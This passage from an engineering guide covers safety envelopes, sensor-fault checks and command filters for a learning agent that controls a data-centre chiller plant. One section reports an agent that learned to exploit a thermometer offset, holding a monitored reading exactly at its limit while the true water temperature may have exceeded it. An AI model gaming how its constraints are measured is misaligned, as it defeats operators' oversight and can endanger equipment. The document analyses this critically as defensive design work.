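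Most of these rows describe plants with many simultaneous faults. If the table lists only combinations with at most two machines degraded or out, 45 rows remain, and an engineer can check them in a day. In every other condition, the agent has no permitted command and the fallback runs the plant. If each machine had a problem 5% of the time, independently of the rest, the 45 rows would apply 98% of the time. The problems are probably not independent, though, because the same dirty water flows through all three condensers and they tend to foul together.

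Fouling also shows how coarse a table can be. Suppose "healthy" means at least 90% of rated capacity. To be safe, the row for a healthy plant has to assume that every chiller is at 90%, or 3,150 kW, so three chillers can cover the loss of one only up to a load of 6,300 kW. This is the same limit as for two chillers at full capacity and one at 80%. The table would never permit the agent to run the plant at full load on two chillers, even when the plant was new.

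Continuous derating avoids the bands by putting the estimated capacities straight into a formula. For chillers with capacities C₁, C₂ and C₃, the highest load that the plant can carry after losing any one of them is

C₁ + C₂ + C₃ − (the largest of the three)

This formula gives 7,000 kW for a healthy plant, 6,300 kW with one chiller at 80% and 3,500 kW with one out of service. It works for unequal chillers and for combinations that nobody listed. An engineer only has to check one formula, but any error in a capacity estimate changes the envelope. If an estimate varies between 79% and 81%, the limit varies between 6,265 and 6,335 kW, and at a load of 6,300 kW the required number of running chillers keeps changing. Rounding estimates down to the nearest 5%, and letting them rise only after a test, would prevent this.

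The most practical design probably combines a short table for faults that change what the plant can do, such as a stuck valve or a chiller under repair, with a formula in each row for gradual loss of capacity. For a small plant that rarely runs near full load, a single envelope may still be the best choice, because it keeps working when the diagnosis is wrong.

### Passive and active fault tolerance

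Control engineers study this choice as fault-tolerant control. *Residual Fault Adaptation for Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation Under Runtime Joint Faults* (2026), a study of robot hands, describes the usual three types of method. Passive methods keep a system working without explicit diagnosis. Active methods estimate which fault has occurred, where it is and how severe it is, and then change the controller. Hybrid methods combine the two. A single worst-case envelope is passive, whereas a table or a derating formula is active because the software needs a diagnosis of the plant's health before it can apply the right limits.

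*Human-on-the-loop Resilient Control of InverterBased Resources Under Actuator Degradation* (2026), which covers the electronics that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid, describes a conventional active design. One module diagnoses the fault, for example with a bank of Kalman filters. Each filter predicts the readings under a different assumption about the fault, and the assumption that gives the smallest errors is the most likely explanation. In the example plant, one filter could assume a standby at full capacity and another a standby at 80%. A second module then adjusts the controller and reduces the commands to the degraded part so that they don't exceed what it can deliver.

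When the agent reduces the load on a weak chiller in a cooling plant, the servers still produce the same heat, so the agent has to increase the load on the other chillers or start another machine. The example plant therefore needs a rule about the number of running chillers as well as a lower rating for the weak one.

An active method also depends on informative readings. *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (2025) compared two ways of identifying faults in a simulated Mars satellite. With a control law designed only to keep the satellite pointing correctly, identification failed more than 45% of the time, even over long observation periods. When the controller chose its actions partly to tell the possible faults apart, the failure rate fell rapidly and identification took less time. In one trial, choosing actions this way changed the satellite's motion little.

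The same idea applies to a standby chiller. An agent that runs it at 60% load for a month learns almost nothing about whether it can reach 100%, but an hour at full output would show whether it can. The satellite's controller did worse when the researchers halved the commands available to it. A tight envelope could similarly prevent the agent from testing the capacity the envelope depends on. The simplest solution is to schedule a test when the load is high enough to need the chiller's full output and a healthy chiller is ready to take over.

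*Residual Fault Adaptation for Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation Under Runtime Joint Faults* reports that reinforcement learning is becoming more common in this field because it can adapt to a fault without an exact model of it. But it doesn't always remove the need for diagnosis. In one earlier robot study the paper cites, the learned controller still received each joint's working state as an input.

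A learning agent in a cooling plant could probably adapt to a fouled chiller by shifting load to the clean ones. That would save energy, but the plant would still be 700 kW short after a trip. The adaptation might also hide the fouling by keeping the supply water at its setpoint. The envelope should therefore take its capacities from a separate estimate that the staff can see. These studies concern robots, inverters and a satellite, so they support the general method better than any particular figure for chillers.

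### How nuclear plants write the table

Nuclear power plants have used tables of this kind for decades. The US federal rule 10 CFR 50.36, *Technical specifications* (eCFR), requires every reactor licence to include limiting conditions for operation, which are the lowest levels of equipment capability or performance at which the plant can operate safely. When a reactor doesn't meet one of these conditions, its owner must shut it down or take a remedial action that the specifications permit.

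The entries below come from the *Standard Technical Specifications* for Westinghouse reactors (2021), a template published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Individual plants replace some of its values with their own.

| Equipment out of service | Required action | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| One of five safety valves on a steam generator | reduce power to 72% or less (lower for some reactors) | 4 hours |
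| Two of the five | reduce power to 46% or less | 4 hours |
| Three of the five | reduce power to 28% or less | 4 hours |
| One of two cooling-water trains for plant equipment | repair it | 72 hours |
| One fan in a cooling tower | repair it | 7 days |
| One of two trains that cool the control room | repair it | 30 days |
| Any combination without a listed action | begin shutting down | 1 hour |

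The rows for the safety valves depend only on how many valves work, the same simplification that cut the cooling-plant table to 10,000 rows. The whole reactor's power limit is reduced to match the valves that still work. When two or more valves are out, the staff must also, within 36 hours, lower the power level at which the reactor trips automatically. Whenever a chiller loses capacity, a cooling plant could similarly lower the load at which it raises an alarm.

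The last row covers combinations nobody planned for, so the table can stay short. The specifications also avoid many combined rows with a rule about supporting systems. If a pump fails only because its cooling has failed, the staff generally follow the row for the cooling, after checking that the plant hasn't lost a whole safety function. A chiller plant could likewise treat the failure of a condenser-water pump as a pump fault alone, instead of as a pump fault and a chiller fault together.

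**Time allowed for repair.** The cooling-plant tables described so far have no equivalent of the right-hand column. The NRC explained the column's purpose in a 1980 letter. The specifications require all the redundant parts of a safety system to work so that the plant can survive any single failure. When a part is out for repair, the plant loses that protection and may keep operating only for a limited time.

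The longer a repair takes, the more likely another chiller is to trip before it is finished. Suppose one chiller in the example plant is out for repair, the other two are carrying 6,000 kW, and each of those two trips about once a year. The chance that at least one of them trips is roughly 1.6% during a three-day repair and 15% during a 30-day repair. An owner might reasonably accept the first risk but not the second, although the equipment and load are identical.

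Staff at some reactors are allowed to calculate the time limit for a repair from the current risk, up to a maximum of 30 days, instead of using the fixed value. They must recalculate it before any planned change to the plant's equipment and within 12 hours of an unexpected failure. If they don't yet know whether the fault could affect similar machines, they must include that possibility in the calculation or take other precautions. This would matter for three chillers of the same age and model, because the fault that stopped one may be developing in the others.

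A first version for the example plant could look like this, with repair times that the owner would have to choose:

| Condition of the chillers | What the agent may do | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| All healthy | run the plant at any load up to 7,000 kW | no limit |
| One at 80% | run the plant as usual up to 6,300 kW; above that, keep three running with staff ready to shed load | 30 days |
| One out of service | run the plant up to 3,500 kW; above that, the rule-based controller takes over | 7 days |
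| Anything else | nothing; the rule-based controller takes over | immediately |

When the allowed time runs out, a reactor shuts down. A data centre can't easily do the same, because it has to keep cooling its servers. Its owner could limit the computing load so that the remaining chillers can carry it with one in reserve, or hire a temporary chiller. If neither is possible, the deadline can't be enforced, and the owner should admit that the plant will sometimes run without a spare.

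Somebody also has to decide which row of the table applies. NRC's *Operability Guidance* describes a formal process for judging whether equipment still complies with its specification. The answer is generally yes or no, so a nuclear-style table would count a chiller at 80% as out of service if the safety analysis assumed 100%. That is simple and cautious, but it would lower the example plant's limit from 6,300 to 3,500 kW. Derating the chiller is worth the extra trouble here if the owner tests it regularly.

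The nuclear specifications include such tests. Typically, staff run each cooling-tower fan for at least 15 minutes every 31 days. Every 18 months, they confirm that the fan starts automatically and that the control room's cooling can remove its assumed heat load. Staff may also return equipment to service solely to test it, even when it still counts as out of service under the specifications. An envelope for a cooling plant needs the same exception, because otherwise there would be no way to show that a derated chiller had recovered.

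### When a recovery action expires

Some deadlines are much shorter than the time a repair takes, as in the failure at Microsoft's Sydney site, part of the Azure cloud region Australia East. According to Microsoft's account in DatacenterDynamics, lightning struck electrical equipment about 29 km away, and the voltage dip that followed at 08:41 UTC on 30 August 2023 left 13 chillers across the site needing a manual restart.

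The two affected halls had five chillers running and two on standby. According to the preliminary review in iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus*, all five running chillers faulted and only one of the standby chillers worked. The chillers had failed to send their pumps the signal to run, which prevented the automatic restart. A table based on the condition of each machine might have listed all seven chillers as healthy that morning, because the weakness was in their shared restart logic.

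The staff went from building to building and reached the five chillers that served the two halls last. By then the water was too warm for a restart. Restarting a chiller had been a valid recovery action when the staff set out, but it stopped being one while they were working elsewhere on the site.

Microsoft began shutting down the remaining servers in the halls at 11:34 UTC, nearly three hours after the voltage dip, and the chillers were running again at 12:12. Hall temperatures returned to normal by 13:30. Microsoft didn't finish restoring every service until 3 September, partly because the heat had damaged some storage hardware.

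Microsoft first blamed a staff shortage and raised the night team from three to seven. After a later review, it concluded that the original team would have been large enough if it had restarted the chillers with the highest heat load first. A simplified case with two buildings supports this. Both have loops like the example plant's, but one has a load of 7,000 kW and the other 2,000 kW. Both lose all cooling when their water is at 11.5 °C. Their chillers cannot start once the water is above 20 °C, and a technician needs five minutes for each restart.

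If the technician begins with the quieter building, its single chiller is running after five minutes. At ten minutes, when the technician could start one in the busy building, the water there is at 21.5 °C and the chiller won't start. If the technician begins with the busy building instead, its first chiller starts with the water at 16.5 °C and its second at 19 °C. The quieter building has warmed only to about 16 °C when the technician starts its chiller at 15 minutes, and both buildings recover. The technician should start where the water will pass the restart limit soonest, which also depends on the water's current temperature and the size of the loop.

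Microsoft has since adopted the load-based order and changed its chiller management system so that the chillers restart automatically. According to Control Global's *Microsoft Australian East Data Center control system cyber incident*, Microsoft also planned to improve its reporting of chilled-water temperature so that staff could decide sooner when to move work elsewhere or shut down equipment.

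An envelope should therefore state when each recovery action stops working. For the example plant, the entry for restarting a chiller would include the 20 °C limit, and the entry for shedding load would include the 25 minutes available when the standby is weak. If deciding to stop servers took as long as it did in Sydney, those 25 minutes would run out more than two hours before the decision was made. So the owner would have to authorise the load reduction in advance and choose which servers stop first.

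## Handling sensors that drift, stick or fail

A rule such as "supply water at most 15 °C" is meant to limit the water's actual temperature, but software can only check the thermometer reading. The example plant's margin allows for a thermometer error of up to 0.5 K. If the error is larger, the water can be too warm even though the agent obeys every rule and the logs show no violation.

### Two thermometers that disagreed

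In one of the plants that Luo and colleagues describe, a limit of 45 °F (7.2 °C) applied to the reading of a thermometer in the common supply pipe. Each chiller used its own thermometer to hold its setpoint. One chiller's thermometer read 2 °F (1.1 K) higher than the one in the pipe, so when the chiller was set to 45 °F, the pipe thermometer read 43 °F. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the pipe reading exactly to the limit.

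The agent could do this without a model of sensor calibration, because its networks predicted the pipe reading from the setpoints and other inputs, and in the data the pipe reading was lower than the setpoint. Luo and colleagues list this behaviour among the improvements the agent discovered, which is fair if the pipe thermometer was accurate. If the chiller's thermometer was accurate instead, the water was 2 °F too warm, and the pipe reading, which defined the limit, would not have shown it.

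| True water temperature | Chiller set to 45 °F | Chiller set to 47 °F |
|---|---|---|
| If the pipe thermometer is right | 43 °F | 45 °F |
| If the chiller's thermometer is right | 45 °F | 47 °F |

A setpoint of 45 °F stays within the limit whichever thermometer is right, but 47 °F does so only if the pipe thermometer is right. An engineer who didn't know which one to believe could have used an action constraint to cap the chiller setpoints at 45 °F. If the pipe thermometer was right, the cap would have increased compressor work by roughly 5%. A technician with a good reference thermometer could have found out which reading was correct and perhaps made the cap unnecessary.

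Luo and colleagues looked for such disagreements by plotting the two readings against each other when only one chiller was running. All the water in the pipe then comes from that chiller, so the readings should match, apart from a small difference because the thermometers are in slightly different places. In one graph, the points jumped when someone recalibrated the chiller thermometers.

Recalibration can cause a breach. Suppose the pipe thermometer was right and a technician corrects the chiller's. A setpoint of 47 °F now produces water at 47 °F, but the agent's model still predicts 45 °F because nearly all its data come from before the correction. The technician should record the calibration in the control system, and the envelope should cap the chiller setpoints at the limit until the model's predictions match the readings again.

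### A hidden breach in the example plant

Suppose the supply thermometer in the example plant reads 1 K low, twice the error the margin allows for. The agent keeps the reading at 11.5 °C, the highest setpoint from which the plant can survive a chiller trip at full load.

| Event | Reading | True temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Agent holds its highest setpoint | 11.5 °C | 12.5 °C |
| Water rises 0.5 K above the setpoint | 12.0 °C | 13.0 °C |
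| A chiller trips and the standby starts five minutes later | 14.5 °C | 15.5 °C |

Before the chiller trips, the error has no visible effect. Afterward, the water passes the 15 °C limit and stays above it until the load falls or the chiller comes back online, while the log shows a peak of 14.5 °C.

If the thermometer reads 1 K high instead, the agent keeps the water at 10.5 °C and wastes about 49 kW of compressor power at full load. That costs money but is safe, so the checks matter most when the thermometer reads low.

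A controller tends to hide this kind of error because it adjusts the plant until the faulty reading is back on target. *Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* (2026) demonstrates this in a simulation of a machine that splits water with an electric current. After a sensor fault of 2 amperes, the reading kept following the target, but the true output did not. In the example plant, an alarm on the supply reading alone would also miss the error. Luo and colleagues' system automatically stopped the agent if it exceeded a limit by more than a set tolerance, but a thermometer that reads low could prevent that stop too.

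### Checking one reading at a time

The simplest checks test whether a reading is physically possible. Luo and colleagues found missing readings, impossible values, sudden jumps and sensors stuck at one value in their data. They also found sensors whose units differed from those of the limits, which can disable a limit completely. If the limit is 45 °F and the sensor reports 7.2 in degrees Celsius, the software compares 7.2 with 45 and will never detect a breach.

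For the supply thermometer in the example plant, the first checks could be:

| Check | Treat the reading as faulty if |
|---|---|
| Range | it is below 0 °C or above 40 °C |
| Jump | it changes by more than 6 K in a minute |
| Stuck | it is identical to the last decimal for 30 minutes while the load or setpoint changes |
| Units | it disagrees with a hand-held thermometer when someone installs or replaces the sensor |

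The jump limit comes from the plant's physics. Even if all the cooling stopped at once, the supply water could warm only to the temperature of the returning water, which is 5.6 K higher at full load. The range has to be wide because software that rejected everything above 20 °C would discard correct readings during a complete cooling failure.

A stuck thermometer is dangerous well before the 30 minutes are up. After a chiller trip at full load, water at 11.5 °C reaches 15 °C in seven minutes if no standby chiller starts. The trip signal should therefore start the standby without waiting for the temperature to rise.

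*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes stricter checks for a forecasting model that learns from hotel air-conditioning data every five minutes. Each reading must pass five gates before it can affect the model. The first two fill in missing readings and clip temperatures to a physical range. The others stop invalid numbers, oversized learning steps and corrupted cycles. One bad reading can then change each model parameter by only a small fixed amount, and the next good reading pushes the parameters back.

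Clipping works for isolated errors, but a thermometer that has drifted gives no good readings to correct the model. Its 288 readings a day all push the model in the same direction, so the model gradually learns the error. Clipping is also less suitable for enforcing limits than for learning, because it can turn a failed sensor's output into a believable temperature. The software that enforces the envelope should mark such a reading as faulty, not just replace it with the nearest permitted value.

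### Comparing several sensors

A drifting thermometer passes all the single-reading checks, so the software has to compare it with something else. The simplest method is to install three thermometers in the same pipe and use the median. If they read 11.5, 12.4 and 12.6 °C, the median is 12.4 °C and the average 12.2 °C. If the first one fails completely and reads 0 °C, the median doesn't change, but the average drops to 8.3 °C.

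The controller in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) learned how fans and water valves affected the air on a Google server floor. It then regulated the median of each local group of temperature and pressure sensors, partly to cope with failed sensors.

Medians can hide a real problem when the sensors are in different places. If the air entering five racks is at 22, 22, 23, 23 and 29 °C, the median is 23 °C, but the servers in the last rack are too hot. An engineer can use medians to steer the cooling, but a limit that protects servers should apply to the hottest reading that passes the checks. If there are only two thermometers and they disagree, an engineer knows that one is wrong but not which. Even three can be wrong together, such as when a technician calibrated them all against the same faulty reference.

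Taking the median of one sensor's recent readings is a different method and can do harm. Saad Saoud (2026), in *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing*, simulated a ventilation controller that acted on carbon dioxide readings every 15 minutes. With raw readings, its decisions differed in 2.59% of steps from those of a controller given the true values. With the median of the last three readings, the share rose to 6.31%, with no meaningful benefit to air quality, energy use or comfort. The likely reason is that the median responds late to real changes. In the example plant, three readings taken five minutes apart could be 11.5, 11.5 and 14.0 °C after a trip, and their median would still be 11.5 °C.

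### Estimating a reading from others

If the pipe has only one thermometer, software can estimate what it should read. In the example plant, the supply mixes water from the running chillers, so its temperature is the flow-weighted average of their outlet temperatures. Two chillers with equal flows and outlets at 12.4 and 12.6 °C should give a supply of 12.5 °C. If the pipe thermometer reads 11.5 °C, it differs from the estimate by 1 K, so something is wrong.

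More elaborate methods estimate the size of an error and correct for it. *Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* reports that its method detected each fault soon after it began, estimated it well and adjusted the control signal. In *Sensor fault diagnosis and correction for data center cooling system*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024) combined a machine-learning classifier with a statistical method to detect, identify and correct biased sensors together. An older method in *Robust sensor fault diagnosis and validation in HVAC systems* gave satisfactory estimates of sensor errors at a working chiller plant in a commercial building.

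If a model is trained while the supply thermometer already reads 1 K low, its estimates will also be low and won't reveal the fault. The engineer should train the model on data from just after a calibration and display its estimate next to the measured value.

### Missing and old readings

When a reading was missing from the current five-minute window, Luo and colleagues' software used an earlier reading from within a configurable period. This keeps the agent running through short gaps, but it also makes a dead sensor look like a steady one, so the software has to track each reading's age.

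The acceptable age of a reading depends on how fast the quantity can change. An outdoor humidity reading from half an hour ago is probably good enough to choose a tower setpoint. A supply temperature reading from five minutes ago can be 2.5 K too low if a chiller has tripped since. For the example plant, a one-minute age limit on supply temperature readings would keep this error to 0.5 K.

*Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) found that a learned simulator's errors grew as outages lasted longer and affected more sensors. The test removed recent readings from 64 stretches of test data. A short outage of one sensor increased the error in predicted ammonium by 2.2%, and a longer outage of two sensors increased it by 5.1%. The longest outage, which affected several sensors, increased the error by 6.3% for ammonium and 9.6%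 for nitrate. These increases are modest, but the simulator predicts the results of operating plans, so they don't show that an agent could enforce a temperature limit through the same gaps.

The software should never replace a missing reading with zero, because the agent would treat a missing supply temperature as 0 °C and might stop a chiller. Ali and colleagues fill gaps in a sensor's data with an average of its readings at the same time of day over about three previous days. This is sensible for forecasting, but the average cannot show that a chiller failed two minutes ago.

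### Checking the heat balance

The servers' power meters give the engineer an independent check on the water thermometers. At full load they show 7,000 kW, and the water should carry away nearly the same amount of heat:

300 kg/s × 4.19 × 5.57 K ≈ 7,000 kW

If the supply thermometer reads 1 K low, the difference between return and supply temperatures appears to be 6.57 K, and the calculated heat rises to about 8,260 kW, which is 18% too high. An error this large is easy to detect if the check is accurate to 5%.

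To get the result accurate to within 5%, the engineer first has to match the two thermometers with the compressors off, as when estimating a chiller's capacity. Otherwise, opposite errors of 0.5 K in the thermometers, which the margin allows, would alone shift the result by 18%. After matching, an alarm set at a 10% discrepancy would catch an error of 1 K, which would appear as a discrepancy of 13–23%. An error of 0.5 K would appear as 4–14% and might not trigger the alarm, but the normal margin covers it.

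The load also has to be steady for this check to work. If the whole loop warms by 0.1 K a minute, the water absorbs about 700 kW that the chillers haven't removed, and the balance is off by 10% even with perfect sensors. Averaging over an hour removes most of this effect. That makes the check too slow to help during a chiller trip, but still fast enough to catch drift, which takes weeks or months.

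The heat balance shows that something is wrong without showing what:

| Fault | Change in calculated heat |
|---|---|
| Supply thermometer 1 K low | +18% |
| Return thermometer 1 K high | +18% |
| Flow meter 18% high | +18% |
| Both thermometers 1 K low | none |

Comparing the supply reading with the chillers' outlet thermometers separates the first fault from the next two, because only a faulty supply reading would disagree with them. The last fault is harder to find. Matching the thermometers to each other doesn't show whether both are right, so a technician still has to check at least one against a reference from time to time.

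### The cost of false alarms

Suppose the supply thermometer has a serious fault on 1% of days. A check detects 90% of these faults but also raises a false alarm on 5% of healthy days. In 10,000 days there would be:

| | Days | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty thermometer | 100 | 90 |
| Healthy thermometer | 9,900 | 495 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are real. Healthy days so outnumber faulty ones that even a check with a low false-alarm rate produces mostly false alarms. The staff would get about 18 false alarms a year from this thermometer alone.

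False alarms become more frequent as the number of sensors grows. Luo and colleagues' agent used 50 measurements. If each had an independent check with the same 5% rate, at least one would raise a false alarm on 92% of days, and an agent that stopped at every alarm would rarely get through a day without stopping. For AI-controlled cooling, Talib recommends temperature, pressure and flow sensors, ideally every five to ten racks. That gives the software more readings to compare, but it also adds sensors to maintain and checks that can go wrong.

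Requiring two checks to agree greatly reduces false alarms. If both have the error rates above and are independent, together they detect 81% of faults, down from 90% with one check, and raise a false alarm on only 0.25% of healthy days. About 77% of alarms are then real. However, the checks may fail together, since a sudden change in load can upset both the heat balance and the comparison with the chillers.

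An engineer needs records of both faulty and healthy operation to measure these rates. Berkeley Lab's *Chiller plant* data set, which comes from a simulated plant with three chillers, is a start. Each file contains either no fault or one type of fault at a stated severity. The simulated building has 12 storeys with an air handler on each, so an owner would still have to measure the false-alarm rate on the real data centre. Running the checks for a few months without letting them change anything would be enough for a first estimate.

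### What the envelope should do on an alarm

Since most alarms may be false, the first response should waste little energy, which usually means widening the margin. If the pipe thermometer reads 11.5 °C and the readings at the chillers' outlets imply 12.5 °C, the software can apply the limit to the warmer figure, and the agent then has to cool the water by 1 K. If the pipe thermometer was right, this wastes about 1,200 kWh in a day at full load. Eighteen such days a year would waste about 21 MWh, which is a reasonable loss for protecting the servers against a real fault.

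Dropping the sensor makes sense when it has clearly failed and a good substitute exists. The substitute needs its own margin. If the estimate from the chillers' outlets could be off by up to 1 K instead of 0.5 K, the highest setpoint falls from 11.5 to 11.0 °C. The software must also replace the reading wherever the agent uses it as an input, and exclude data from the faulty period from training.

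The agent should stop when no trustworthy measurement remains for a critical limit. But if the rule-based controller that takes over relies on the same faulty thermometer, it could keep the water just as warm. In the example plant, a safer fallback would set every available chiller to a fixed 10 °C, with each chiller using its own thermometer to maintain it.

| Finding | Response in the example plant |
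|---|---|
| Supply reading and estimate differ by up to 0.5 K | none |
| They differ by more than 0.5 K, and the cause is unclear | apply the limit to the warmer value and ask a technician to check |
| Supply thermometer stuck, missing or out of range | use the estimate, with a highest setpoint of 11.0 °C |
| No reliable reading or estimate | stop the agent and set the chillers to 10 °C |

The wider margin should stay until a technician has checked the sensor. If it ended whenever the readings agreed again, a thermometer with an intermittent fault would keep switching the envelope back to its warmer limit.

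### Experiments with faulty sensors

In recent simulations, the harm from a sensor fault depends on the direction of the error, but estimates of how much harm these faults do differ. *Fault impact analysis and prioritization for chilled water plants* (Yang, Lin and Zhang, 2026) simulated 27 fault scenarios in a plant with chillers and free cooling. A supply-water thermometer that read 2 K high barely changed energy use in free cooling alone but increased it substantially when the chillers were also running. Supply-air thermometers that read too low caused severe safety problems in both modes. Over a year, faults raised energy use by up to 38.4% or left the plant unsafe for up to 8,115 hours, about 93% of the time.

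*Performance of Fully Fault Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Chilled Water Plants*, by the same researchers, tests a predictive controller that adapts its model to faults. The controller coped with a supply-water thermometer that read low or slightly high, though a reading 4 K too high raised energy use by up to 16.8%. But it failed to identify errors in the supply-air thermometer, and when that thermometer read low, the plant was unsafe for all 168 hours of the test.

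Saad Saoud's results look much more reassuring. Even with eight times the normal drift, the ventilation controller made the wrong decision in only 7.00% of steps, and air quality, energy use and comfort hardly changed. But drift in that simulation was random, so some of the 20 zones got too much air and others too little, and the effects could largely cancel in the averages. In a chiller plant, one thermometer that reads low can make the water too warm for every hall. The ventilation controller also used a simple threshold rule, which doesn't search for the cheapest setting near a limit as an agent does.

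Evidence on learned controllers comes mostly from other fields. *Imitation Learning for Satellite Attitude Control under Unknown Perturbations* (2025) trained a reinforcement-learning agent to point a simulated satellite and added errors to its gyroscope. The agent could handle random noise of 0.1° per second, but it could handle drift only after the researchers reduced the drift parameter to 0.0001° per second. The two figures aren't directly comparable because drift accumulates. Still, the result is consistent with the example plant, where random noise averages out over a few readings but a steady error does not.

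*Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports a field trial with a problem much like the one Luo and colleagues had with two thermometers. A learning agent controlled a home's heating and cooling through a thermostat. The agent used the return-air temperature, but the thermostat used its own coarser sensor and often stopped the equipment early. As a result, the home used less energy than the agent predicted, and the agent learned from biased data, which can happen even when both sensors work. The researchers accepted this mismatch deliberately because the return-air sensor gave them better data.

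Training on simulated faults may help, but random faults are not enough. *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* (2025) trained simulated vehicles to merge while their sensors failed at random. It then trained a second agent to choose the most harmful faults. Collisions hardly increased, but the vehicles took significantly longer to finish merging. In a cooling plant, a similarly harmful fault would be a thermometer that reads low at full load just before a chiller trips, a combination that would seldom occur if faults were chosen at random.

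*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for detecting abnormal inputs to learning agents, shuffles some readings in time, so that each value is still plausible but no longer fits the others. This fault is also worth copying. A range check would miss it, but a heat balance could catch it.

None of these experiments tested a learning agent with deliberately false readings in a working chiller plant. Ali and colleagues' agent is closer to practical use than most, but it has run only in shadow mode, on 104 hotel air-conditioning units. In shadow mode, the software records the agent's commands without carrying them out, so it can show that a faulty thermometer would have changed a command, but not how warm the rooms would then have become.

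## Checking each command before it reaches the plant

A safety filter is software between the agent and the plant that blocks or corrects commands that would take the plant outside the envelope. It can run inside the agent, in the plant's control system, or in both. Google ran filters in both when it gave an agent control of cooling in several data centres in 2018.

### Google's two checks

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a cycle that repeated every five minutes. Software in the cloud read thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The agent chose the actions with the lowest predicted energy use among those that met limits set by the data-centre operators. It sent them to the data centre, where the local control system checked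 them against its own limits before carrying them out.

This double check was one of eight safety mechanisms:

- continuous monitoring for breaches of the limits
- automatic transfer to a neutral state after a breach
- smooth transfers, to avoid sudden changes in the plant
- two-layer verification of each action
- constant communication between the cloud and the plant
- uncertainty estimates, which eliminate actions in which the agent has little confidence
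- rules and heuristics as a backup controller
- human override at any time

Google also kept the agent to a narrower range than it might have used, and accepted smaller energy savings in return.

A second check adds much less protection if it shares limits or data with the first. Suppose each check misses one dangerous command in 100. If they fail independently, both miss one in 10,000. But if half of the first check's misses come from errors in a thermometer that the second check also uses, both miss about one in 200. Gamble and Gao say that the local system had its own constraints, but they don't say whether it had its own sensors.

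Separate lists of limits help even when the agent and the local check use the same sensors. If somebody enters 17 °C instead of 15 °C in the agent's list, a local list with the right figure catches the mistake, but one copied from the agent's list would contain the same error.

The local system can also use newer data. Luo and colleagues' agent had a minute to compute each command, and a chiller can trip in that time. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts on the physical world, describes a remedy in which each group of commands has an expiry time, after which the software withholds them unless it has checked them again. One minute would be a sensible lifetime in the example plant, since it is also the age limit for supply temperature readings.

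In Luo and colleagues' plants, the building management system ran its own safety checks and could modify a command before passing it on. Such changes can mislead an agent that learns from its own records. Suppose the agent sends a setpoint of 14 °C and the local system lowers it to 11.5 °C. If the records include only the 14 °C, the agent learns that this setpoint produces water at 11.5 °C. Ali and colleagues avoid this in their hotel system by recording the command the equipment actually carried out.

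Their system also includes a simple but useful check, which lets a valve move by at most 10 percentage points per five-minute step from its last executed position. A request to go from 40% to 75% therefore becomes 50%. The rules in this layer have no learned parameters, so retraining cannot loosen them. But opening the valve from 40% to 100% takes half an hour, even if the room is overheating. A data centre would need a higher rate limit for adding cooling than for reducing it.

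### Discarding risky candidates

Luo and colleagues' agent filtered its own candidate commands, using the margin described earlier, which grows when its ten neural networks disagree. For a reading with an upper limit, it kept a candidate only if

μ + ασ ≤ limit

where μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation and α is a caution factor, which the team set to 1. With a limit of 45 °F (7.2 °C), a candidate with an average of 44.2 °F and a standard deviation of 0.5 °F passes, because the sum is 44.7 °F. A candidate with 44.6 °F and 0.8 °F fails at 45.4 °F, although its average is below the limit.

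The agent usually chose the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for disagreement among the networks. In the 5% of decisions when it explored, it instead favored commands for which the networks' energy predictions disagreed. The filter ran first in both cases, so exploratory commands had to meet the same temperature limit.

A caution factor of 1 is fairly permissive. If σ described the real forecast error and the errors were normally distributed, a command exactly at the edge of the filter would break the limit 16% of the time. A factor of 2 would reduce this to about 2%, but would reject both candidates in the example. Searching up to 100,000 candidates increases the risk. If the networks underestimate the water temperature for a few of them, those candidates pass the filter more easily, and warmer water may also make them look cheaper to run.

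The filter needs a model whose predictions change with the command. If the model predicts the same temperature for every candidate command, the filter will either pass them all or reject them all. The predictions of Luo and colleagues' early models did not depend on the commands, so the team wrote tests that changed one command, such as a chiller setpoint by 0.5 °F, and compared the change in the prediction with the change expected from expert knowledge and past data. They collected a few dozen of these relationships, and a new model's average score on them became the main factor in deciding whether to use it.

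### When all the models agree and are wrong

Disagreement among the networks is a poor guide to faults in the equipment. The ten networks had the same structure and training data, and differed only in their random starting weights and the order of that data. They tend to disagree about conditions that are rare in the data, where the data leave room for different answers. When equipment degrades, familiar conditions can lead to a different result, but the networks may still agree on the old one.

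Suppose the example plant is carrying 7,000 kW on two chillers with the supply at 11.5 °C. One chiller has lost a fifth of its capacity, and nobody has noticed. The networks' training data includes thousands of hours with the same load, setpoint and weather in which the chillers were working normally.

| | Supply reading in 15 minutes |
|---|---|
| Average prediction | 11.6 °C |
| Prediction plus one standard deviation of 0.1 K | 11.7 °C |
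| Highest reading allowed in normal running | 12.0 °C |
| Actual reading, with cooling 700 kW short | 13.0 °C |

The command passes the check easily, and the water ends up 1 K above the limit. More networks would not help, because they would learn from the same year of fault-free data. An input that changes with the fault, such as the gap between refrigerant and water temperature, might make the networks disagree, but this is not guaranteed.

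The prediction error is much better evidence. It is 1.4 K in this example, or 14 times the standard deviation, and the software can measure it after 15 minutes. A filter could therefore use the larger of the networks' disagreement and their recent errors as its margin. This filter would still allow the first bad command, so the plant also needs an action constraint based on a separate capacity estimate.

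### Correcting a command

Many learning agents produce only one command at a time, so if the filter rejects it, there may be no alternative. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) instead make the smallest change to the command that lets it meet the limit.

Their method starts with a linear model of each limited reading:

next reading ≈ current reading + g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ + …

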